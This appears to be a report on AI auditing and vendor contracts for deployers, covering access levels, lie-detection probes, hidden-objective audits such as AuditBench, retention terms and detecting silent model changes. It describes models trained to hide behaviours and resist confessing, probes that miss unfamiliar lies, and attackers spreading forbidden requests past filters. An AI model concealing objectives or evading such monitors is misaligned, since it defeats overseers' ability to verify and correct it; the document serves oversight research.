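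| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, token probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

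Data and computing power mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. The score was the average error in the estimate, on a scale where a gap of 1 means the model gives a positive answer for everyone in one group and no one in the other. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

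A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs, and the bank can run the test without access to the model's activations. Sampling error limits the estimate's precision, but it shrinks as the sample grows. If two groups have refusal rates q₁ and q₂, and the auditor tests n₁ and n₂ applicants from them, the standard error of the gap is √(q₁(1−q₁)/n₁ + q₂(1−q₂)/n₂). With refusal rates near 30%, testing 1,000 men and 1,000 women gives a standard error of about two percentage points, and testing 4,000 of each reduces it to about one.

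The second task is to detect manipulated responses, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues picked a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

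With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had. Averaged over all the budgets, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer, which is closest to the input, 0.05. The total of roughly 0.69 is far from reliable, though the average includes probes that had only one query per model. Beyond about 100 queries, more data helped little.

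Collecting more answers doesn't help an auditor detect a swap, because each swapped answer is one the model really gives to a different input. To spot the swap from answers alone, the auditor would already need to know how the model responds to each input, and could learn this only from answers the developer may have swapped. Activations in the model's hidden layers, especially the early ones, still carry traces of the input that produced them, so inspecting them can reveal that it wasn't the input the auditor submitted.

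The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the test, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite answer. These inputs were close calls for the model, with raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. A more determined developer might fake the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer, but the auditor would need a powerful probe and many samples to catch it.

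This result also means that a black-box fairness audit needs little access only if the test answers come from the model that screens real applicants. The bank therefore needs some assurance that they do, which tests for substituted models can partly provide.

The third task was lie detection, using large language models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes' input included the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

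An overseer who wants to detect lies of this sort could therefore ask for one layer of activations instead of the whole model, which a provider might find easier to grant. The benefit varies by model. With the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, and Mistral was the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user announced a harmful plan and the model lied by choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes there scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance, and on both models they did better with token probabilities than with full access. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail makes a probe fit too closely to the lies it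 trained on. An overseer therefore can't assume that a lie detector's high score on the kinds of lies in its training set will carry over to other kinds.

### How far the experiments reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and learned from artificial data, so they are very different from a language model that reads loan applications. For the fairness task, the probes also learned from 1,155 models whose true gaps Goyal and colleagues had already measured, which is help that no working auditor has. The scores are a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same access.

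Computing power may matter in the fairness task largely because the task used probes. An auditor can find the difference between two averages by subtracting one from the other, but a probe has to learn to do this from examples. With 100 queries, some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide. For lie detection, logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every setting.

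These numbers therefore shouldn't serve as an exchange rate in contracts. But the first two tasks differ for a reason that doesn't depend on model size. More answers improve an estimate of what a model answers on average, but they don't show whether the answers are genuine. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together. A provider that offers "black-box access" but limits the auditor to 100 queries has not offered enough for a fairness audit.

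### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets an auditor only query a model and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and such guesses have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A black-box auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

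One example is testing whether a model tells users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for political flattery. An auditor with white-box access could check whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence than the conversations alone that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

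Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, viewed black-box access more favorably. They called it the minimum for an informative audit and wrote that its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, have since shown how much this depends on the developer reporting honest answers. The two positions are otherwise compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit can be too little for a demanding task.

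A 2025 experiment seemed to support Casper and colleagues. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team with only an API did not. The experiment included only one model and one API team. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result can't show which of the two mattered.

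A later, larger study gave a different picture. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. They used an AI agent instead of human teams to investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

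With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, such as ones that forced the audited model to continue a sentence the agent had begun. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confessing. One white-box tool, which altered activations to make the audited model more honest, led it to admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

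The results are encouraging for overseers with API access, with two reservations. The best tools need an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer or send text outside the usual chat format, so an auditor who wants to use them should request those features specifically. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, which the three successful teams had in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis, so a more capable investigator might find the white-box tools more useful.

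The results of tests like these depend on how researchers build the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two other collections of models with planted behaviours. In one, 80 models followed a secret rule about whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged their general abilities, and on one measure their written reasoning was less than half as natural as the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method. Results from the logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's middle layers into words, improved more for models whose general abilities recovered more. Damaged test models may partly explain why the logit lens did little to help the agent in AuditBench.

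The evidence since 2024 therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper. Auditors with black-box tools can find many planted behaviours, often more than with today's white-box tools. But even with the best tools, the agent failed in about four runs out of ten, so an auditor who finds no such behaviours through an API can't conclude that the model has none.

### Why providers object, and how they could share more safely

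Providers have sound reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets. Training data and logs can contain personal information. With enough access to activations and gradients, someone might reconstruct part of the weights. A version of the model without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Ordinary API access carries some of these risks too, since people have used it to extract training data and to train rival models on a model's answers. A provider that sells API access already accepts those risks from its customers.

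Several technical measures would reduce the added risk. A provider can offer a research API that runs an auditor's analysis and returns only the results. It can also give auditors a mock model to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one. Some risk remains even if the weights stay on the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, but certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the rest.

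A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. The provider loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. The auditor never holds the weights, and the provider never sees the questions, so it can't prepare for them. But all parties must be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them at scale. An enclave also doesn't prove by itself that the model inside is the one customers use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could help, because they let a provider show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model.

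The remaining measures are physical and legal. Auditors can work at the provider's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors already work under similar duties. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a rival, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

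These arguments are convincing for a small number of vetted evaluators, such as the research group METR. They are much weaker for a bank, because no provider could host thousands of business customers in its offices. A bank can realistically expect outputs, its own logs and some documentation, and would do better to negotiate over query limits, a stable model version and records of what the filters did.

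### What an overseer can still say with less

An overseer who loses some access can still make a finding, but it has to be a weaker one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, instructions and stored documents, and replay the parts of the system it controls. The model's provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who has only the outputs may have to build a stand-in model and infer the cause from its behaviour, which is much less certain. Nobody has measured how much certainty is lost with each reduction in access.

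An audit report should state the access behind each finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings also state their assumptions and expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This is easier if overseers write down in advance the weaker claim they could support with less access, because they then know what to withdraw when a provider removes a feature.

The table matches eight oversight tasks to the access each needs. The second column gives the least access likely to produce a useful answer, and the third gives a reduced level of access and what the overseer could still say with it. Both columns are judgements based on the research above.

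| Task | Least access needed | What the overseer can still say one grade down |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes between groups | Outputs from one fixed version, usually thousands | With records of real cases only: how outcomes differ, but not whether the model treats matching applications differently |
| Notice changes in live results | Saved outputs with version names | Without version names: that results changed, but not whether the model did |
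| Reconstruct one decision | Logs of the input, instructions, filters and version, as well as the output | With the output alone: what the system answered, but not what led to it |
| Estimate how often a rare bad answer occurs | Token probabilities | With outputs alone: an upper limit (no bad answers in 3,000 independent tries puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence) |
| Check that reported answers are genuine | Activations from several layers, including one near the input | With token probabilities: that a crude swap is unlikely, though a careful one could pass |
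| Flag lies of a known type | Activations from one layer, plus labelled examples | With text and token probabilities: which replies look suspicious, with more mistakes |
| Find abilities that safety training hides | Fine-tuning, or a version without that training | With ordinary outputs: which abilities testers managed to bring out, but not that others are absent |
| Search for a hidden objective | Any analysis of the weights, plus the training data | Without the training data: which suspicious behaviours turned up, but not that the model has no hidden objective |

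## Writing access into the contract

An overseer who knows what access a task needs can try to write that access into the contract. Most customers accept a provider's standard terms with a click, but a large customer can negotiate a signed agreement. Signed agreements are mostly confidential, so the standard terms are the best public evidence of where a negotiation starts.

For the bank that screens loan applications, the main texts are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's services agreement and the cloud terms that Google (2025) applies to the models it hosts. OpenAI's current agreement dates from 1 January 2026. It keeps the 2025 clauses on reduced functionality, damages and deletion of data, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Table entries marked "2025" come from the older version.

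| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of retirement | 60 days, by policy | Two weeks to six months, by policy | 12 months for a service, with exceptions |
| Notice of new terms | 30 days; none if the law changes | 30 days if OpenAI judges the effect material (2025) | 30 days if material; none for new functions or legal changes |
| Warning before suspension | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Reasonable efforts to warn first (2025) | 24 hours to correct a breach of the usage policy; none in other cases |
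| Sale of the provider | Contract can pass to the buyer | Contract can pass to the buyer after 30 days' notice (2025) | Notice within 30 days after the change |
| Termination without fault | 30 days' notice | No general right during the agreed term (2025) | 30 days' notice |

### Versions and new terms

None of these agreements promises that a particular model version will stay available. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is a published policy, and its commercial terms offer the service "as available". OpenAI's 2025 agreement is slightly more helpful because OpenAI warrants that its services will match its documentation in all material respects. A customer could argue that the published retirement schedule is part of that documentation, though an arbitrator might disagree.

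If OpenAI materially reduces what a service can do, the customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. A bank that needs two weeks to rerun its tests would miss the five-day deadline.

Google's 12-month promise looks much safer, but it doesn't apply if Google replaces the service with a "materially similar" one. Google could reasonably call a new Gemini model materially similar to the old one even if the bank's testers reasonably disagreed. Google can also act sooner to avoid a "substantial economic or material technical burden".

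The 12-month promise does not cover preview models. Google normally limits previews to testing, but its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempts some models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Flash, from that limit. A customer can therefore run a live service on a model without the 12-month protection.

The bank should ask for the snapshot's exact name, an earliest retirement date, notice to a named employee, and a period when the old and new versions both run. The best place for these promises is an order form that both companies sign. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form takes precedence over every other document, and later changes to the terms do not affect a signed order form unless the law requires them. An order placed through a web page lacks that protection. Google's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed an offline version.

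Without a signed agreement, somebody at the bank has to watch for new terms. OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" whether a change is material, and it treats continued use as acceptance. Anthropic can change its terms by posting an update, although it also offers email notice. Google changed its terms in September 2026 to let it partially suspend some customers who pay by bank transfer if it suspects they won't pay, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

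In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies that changing their terms without proper notice could be unlawful (Andrews, *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*). But the commission was worried about companies quietly weakening their privacy promises, so its warning does little to help a bank that has lost access to a model version.

### Logs and the 30-day rule for Fable 5

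Many business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers once it has responded. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on every platform that offered them. The research firm Forrester noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for both models and that customers could not opt out (*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*).

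Anthropic had a good safety reason. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a system that checks only one request at a time can easily miss the pattern. It can just as easily miss an espionage campaign spread over many sessions. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

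Customers were constrained by what they had promised other people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a firm that adds a new holder of its data has to notify its own clients and amend their contracts. Some firms also handle material that only their own cleared staff may read, such as privileged legal documents. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

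A customer with a zero-retention agreement had several ways to respond:

- **Stay on an older model.** Anthropic left the terms for earlier Claude models unchanged. This works only until those models retire.
- **Separate the traffic.** A customer could turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace in a zero data* retention organisation explains. On Microsoft's platform, it needed a separate subscription. The bank could then use Fable 5 for public documents and keep loan applications on an older model.
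- **Use a cloud host.** At first, Amazon Bedrock customers had to agree to share their data with the provider (AWS's *Data retention*, in its June version). AWS now reviews the data itself and doesn't pass it to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention* for its European cloud. That helps a bank that objects to Anthropic holding its data, but not one that objects to any storage.
- **Apply for an exception.** Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic decides who is eligible, even on Bedrock, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* reserves its right to withdraw the exception.

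The exception is a temporary step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began phasing in in autumn 2026. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August, which sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

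Willing's headline overstates the reversal, since 30-day retention was still the default in late November. But customers did win a real change. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A medium-sized bank on its own would have had far less influence, which is a good reason to negotiate through an industry group.

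A zero-retention clause should therefore cover future models as well as current ones. If the provider won't agree, the bank can ask it to keep an older model available until a comparable one comes with zero retention. In either case, the bank has to save its own logs, because the provider will normally keep records for 30 days or not at all. OpenAI deletes most customer content within 30 days after a contract ends.

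### Audits, tests and limits on use

Standard audit rights mostly concern security. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives a customer its latest independent audit report on written request, at most once a year. The report could help the bank judge how well OpenAI protects its systems, but not whether a model treats men and women alike. Anthropic's and Google's main terms don't let customers inspect a model or its filters.

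Customers don't need a special audit right to test a model through the API, but their tests can still breach the provider's terms. OpenAI bars customers from bypassing safety measures or getting around rate limits, and Google bars them from using several accounts to avoid a quota. A bank that splits a large fairness test among accounts could therefore be in breach. It should ask the provider for a higher request limit during tests and written permission to attack its own application.

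All three companies also restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Anthropic prohibits customers from building any competing product or service or training competing models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models but lets them develop classifiers that they do not distribute. Google bars customers who use its developer API from developing competing models, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

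These bans matter to a bank that wants to train a small monitoring model or a fallback on its saved answers. OpenAI's exception would probably cover a monitor that sorts answers into acceptable and suspicious. It is less certain to cover a fallback that makes the loan recommendations itself. Anthropic's terms contain no exception for either. The bank should get permission before it spends money on training.

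### Suspension

Anthropic can suspend a customer over an attack, a suspected breach of its rules or a legal prohibition. It can also do so if the service becomes materially more expensive to provide, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. OpenAI's 2025 grounds were narrower, covering only legal requirements, breaches and security emergencies. OpenAI also promised to try to limit the scope of an emergency suspension and to help restore access.

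Providers have a strong case for broad powers here. Suppose a thief steals the bank's API key and uses it to plan a cyberattack. The traffic appears to come from the bank, and a day's notice could give the thief another day to use the key. The victims of the attack have no say in how much notice the bank gets, because they never signed the contract. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. Providers also prefer general wording, such as "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", because they cannot list every attack in advance.

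None of this justifies an immediate suspension over rising costs, which a provider can usually foresee. A large customer should ask the provider to remove rising costs as a ground for suspension or to add a notice period.

For the other grounds, the bank can accept the provider's power to suspend access and negotiate how the provider uses it. The contract could require the provider to suspend one API key before the whole account, call a named employee, explain its reasons within a working day and leave the logs accessible. Google already promises to explain the basis for a suspension on request if the law allows it, so asking for reasons would not be unusual.

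### Sale, termination and transition

When a provider changes owners, the standard terms mostly ensure that the contract continues, but they don't require the new owner to keep the same models or safety staff. Customers can have less freedom than providers to transfer a contract. A bank that sells its whole business needs Anthropic's consent to do so, while OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets either party transfer the contract to a successor.

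Custom contracts can let the provider cancel. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes a limited period after a change of control in which OpenAI could cancel, and OpenAI did so. A bank whose contract has a similar clause should ask for the same right to cancel, and for continued service on the old terms while it switches providers.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives customers the best protection against termination, because OpenAI can generally end the contract early only for a breach or an insolvency. But if the contract does end early, any unpaid minimum commitment is due immediately unless the customer terminated "for cause". The agreement does not specify whether reduced functionality counts as cause, so the bank should settle this before it signs.

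Google's right to end a customer's cloud contract in 30 days also weakens its promise of 12 months' notice. That promise applies, with the exceptions above, only when Google discontinues a service for everyone.

No standard agreement here includes help with transition, and access ends when the contract does. A useful clause would require the provider to keep the old snapshot running for an agreed period, at the existing price, so that the bank can compare it with the replacement and finish handling open complaints.

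### Where the law sets the terms

European banks can rely on regulation as well as bargaining power. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services that a firm buys on a continuing basis, a definition broad enough to include a model API. Its strictest contract rules apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A bank that relies on a model for most lending decisions would struggle to argue that loan screening is not such a function.

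For these functions, Article 28 requires the bank to have an exit strategy. It must identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it sufficiently. The bank must also be able to leave without disrupting its business or breaching its legal duties.

Article 30 says the contract must require the provider to accept access, inspection and audit by the bank, its appointed auditor and the supervisor. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The contract must also include an adequate transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service. Anthropic's standard terms end access on termination, so they would need an addendum to meet this requirement.

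Another Article 30 clause requires the provider to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only uptime, the provider may not have to report a change that makes the model refuse more applicants. The duty is much more likely to cover such a change if the bank adds a service level for accuracy or consistency on a fixed set of test cases.

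DORA makes the bank responsible for securing these clauses. A provider can refuse them, but the bank then cannot lawfully use the service for a critical function. This gives the bank a firm position in negotiations, though it may have to give up the model it wanted. DORA also does not entitle a bank to a fixed model version or a copy of the weights.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers in every industry switch from a provider of "data processing services" to another provider or to their own machines. Customers need to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge for switching.

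The definition of a data processing service covers shared, scalable computing resources that customers can use on demand. A cloud platform such as Bedrock clearly fits, and a provider's own API probably does too, though lawmakers wrote the definition with cloud computing in mind. The customer has to start the switch, and can take its inputs, outputs and related metadata but not the provider's trade secrets, so it can't take the model. These rules would help the bank move its records, but they would not delay the model's retirement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing these rules for customised services, so a buyer of a tailored model should check the text in force.

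US federal agencies use a less tidy mix of government-wide memos and contract clauses. Many buy from suppliers' standing price lists, known as schedules, which the General Services Administration (GSA) manages. The schedule agreements keep the suppliers' standard terms to a surprising extent. OpenAI's keeps the five-day window for leaving after a reduction in functionality, and Anthropic's keeps the ban on competing products.

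Under long-standing GSA clauses, a supplier that believes an agency has broken its licence terms generally has to pursue a formal dispute and keep performing in the meantime, a protection that private customers lack. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget instructed agencies, in memo M-25-22, to write AI contracts that let them test and monitor a system regularly and move their data and models elsewhere, and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. A December 2025 memo, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain documentation for language models, such as the acceptable-use policy and a model card. The memos bind agencies, so a supplier has to meet these requirements only once an agency has put them into its contract.

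GSA proposed a broader AI clause in March 2026. It included a licence to use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose, the issue the Pentagon and Anthropic had recently fallen out over. A contracting officer should check which version, if any, a solicitation includes.

### The limits of a contract

A valid government order overrides a provider's promises, so the standard terms account for such orders. Anthropic and Google can terminate immediately if they reasonably believe the law forbids the service. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excuses failures caused by "governmental action". A bank can ask for its records and for prompt notice of an order, where the order allows this, but it needs a fallback from somewhere else.

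Damages are also a poor substitute for access to a model. All three companies generally limit them to the fees from the previous 12 months. Suppose the bank pays €300,000 a year and spends €1 million on temporary loan officers after losing access. It could recover less than a third of its costs, even if the provider was clearly at fault. It would probably recover less under Anthropic's terms, which exclude the cost of substitute services and any liability for a suspension. A dispute would also take time, and loan applicants would be waiting for an answer. The parties must first try to settle for 45 days under Anthropic's terms and 60 under OpenAI's 2025 agreement.

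A contract also protects mainly the companies that sign it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Google's terms both exclude third-party rights, so the recruitment agency should ask its software maker for a transition period as well as logs and notices.

### A checklist for negotiators

The list starts with the abilities a deployer would find hardest to replace on its own. Logs come last because the bank can save most of what it needs with its own software.

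| Rank | Ability protected | Clause | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | Fixed version | A named snapshot, an earliest retirement date and an overlap with its successor |
| 2 | Test | Permission to test | Written consent to attack the deployer's own application, with a high enough request limit |
| 3 | Stop | Suspension | The affected key first, a call to a named employee and reasons within a working day |
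| 4 | Stop | Transition | Service on the old terms for a fixed period after termination or a sale, unless the law forbids it |
| 5 | Monitor | Notice of changes | Direct notice of changes to filters, routing, data retention and terms |
| 6 | Correct | Use of outputs | Permission to train internal monitors and fallbacks on saved answers |
| 7 | Reconstruct | Records | Export of all logs, and access to the old snapshot for reopened cases |

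## Detecting changes the provider has not announced

A contract can require the provider to announce changes, but the provider can only announce those it knows about, and it may consider some too small to mention. The bank has to test the service itself to catch the rest.

### How a service can change under the same name

A host can point a model's name at a different model. Together AI, a cloud company that runs open-weight models for its customers, does this after three days' notice when it considers the new model an upgrade, according to its *Deprecations*. The policy rules out redirects to models that behave very differently, but Together AI redirects requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. Customers can keep the old model on servers reserved for them, but those who miss the notice get a different model under the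 old name.

New system instructions or filters can change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

One name can also cover several models. Afridi and colleagues note that OpenAI documents GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Claude Fable 5 passes some flagged requests to an older model. If the provider adjusts the router, customers may get a different mix of models.

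A host can also compress a model's weights by storing each number less precisely, which engineers call quantization. The compressed model costs less to run and usually behaves much like the original. Some hosts disclose this, but others may not. Together AI (2026) listed the compression format of several models it added in August. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found in *Model Equality Testing* that only two of the nine hosts they examined disclosed any technique that alters a model's answers.

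### Faults and changes that Anthropic has admitted

Some changes are accidental. On 5 August 2025, a routing fault began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* also describes two faults from late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word.

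Anthropic published its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

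The misrouting affected some customers much more than others, because a customer whose first request went to a wrong server usually had follow-up requests sent there too. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

In spring 2026, the problems were in Anthropic's products, mainly its coding tool Claude Code, and not in the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

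| Date | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic explained in the product | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A fault that kept discarding earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | A system instruction to keep answers short | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

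Anthropic had tested the April instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. A bank that tested only the API would have found nothing wrong either, even though its programmers were using a worse tool. An overseer therefore has to test the product its staff use as well as the underlying model.

### Sending a fixed set of prompts on a schedule

The simplest test is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers with saved ones. The bank could invent several hundred loan applications, save the answers from the model version it approved, and send the applications again every day with the same instructions and settings. It would then compare the figures it cares about, such as how often the model declines to make a recommendation.

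Suppose the model normally declines for 2% of applications, and the bank wants to notice if a new filter raises this to 5%. The number of answers it needs on each side is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.05. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. The bank therefore needs about 585 reference answers and 585 new ones.

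If the bank runs this test every day, it can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and staff will soon learn to ignore them. To expect only one, it has to lower the false-alarm rate to 1 in 365. This replaces 1.96 with about 3.0, and the test then needs about 1,100 answers on each side. The bank can collect fewer new answers each day if it collects a larger reference set once. With 5,000 reference answers, it needs about 830 new ones a day. But every daily test then depends on the same reference set, so an unrepresentative one could cause false alarms day after day.

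By rerunning fixed prompts, the bank can detect only changes that affect the responses to those prompts and the figures it compares. General benchmarks can miss compression because it may barely change a model's score. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a broad knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

Scoring can also mistake a change in format for a change in ability. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and reported large changes in how well they did on several tasks. Critics replied that the study had partly measured changes in format. For example, the newer version put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring treated this as code that would not run. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the versions were also openly different,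 so the study was not evidence of a silent change. It is now mainly of historical interest, but testers should still score format and content separately.

### Comparing whole answers

A two-sample test looks for any difference between two sets of answers, so the tester doesn't have to guess what might change. The version by Gao and colleagues, called model equality testing, uses a statistic known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures whether answers resemble others from their own set more than they resemble answers from the other set:

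MMD = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Their main test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one). Suppose two old answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two new answers, but an old and a new answer match at only 14. The MMD, before any scaling, is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

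To test whether an MMD of 12 is higher than chance would produce, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the MMD. The tester repeats this about 1,000 times and raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD of 12 or more.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each. In simulations of changes such as compression and watermarking, it had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected fp16, a mild form of compression, much less often. It could usually detect fine-tuning, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

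Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine hosts that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model's would. Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, a host whose services all passed. The researchers say they did not share the research with any host before publishing it.

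The test performs poorly when only some requests go to a different model. Cai and colleagues simulated a host that sent 20% of requests to a compressed copy, and the test detected this about as rarely as it raised false alarms. In their experiments, it also detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, well below the median that Gao and colleagues reported across several kinds of change. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of requests, so a test like this could easily have missed it unless it was run by a customer whose requests kept going to the wrong servers.

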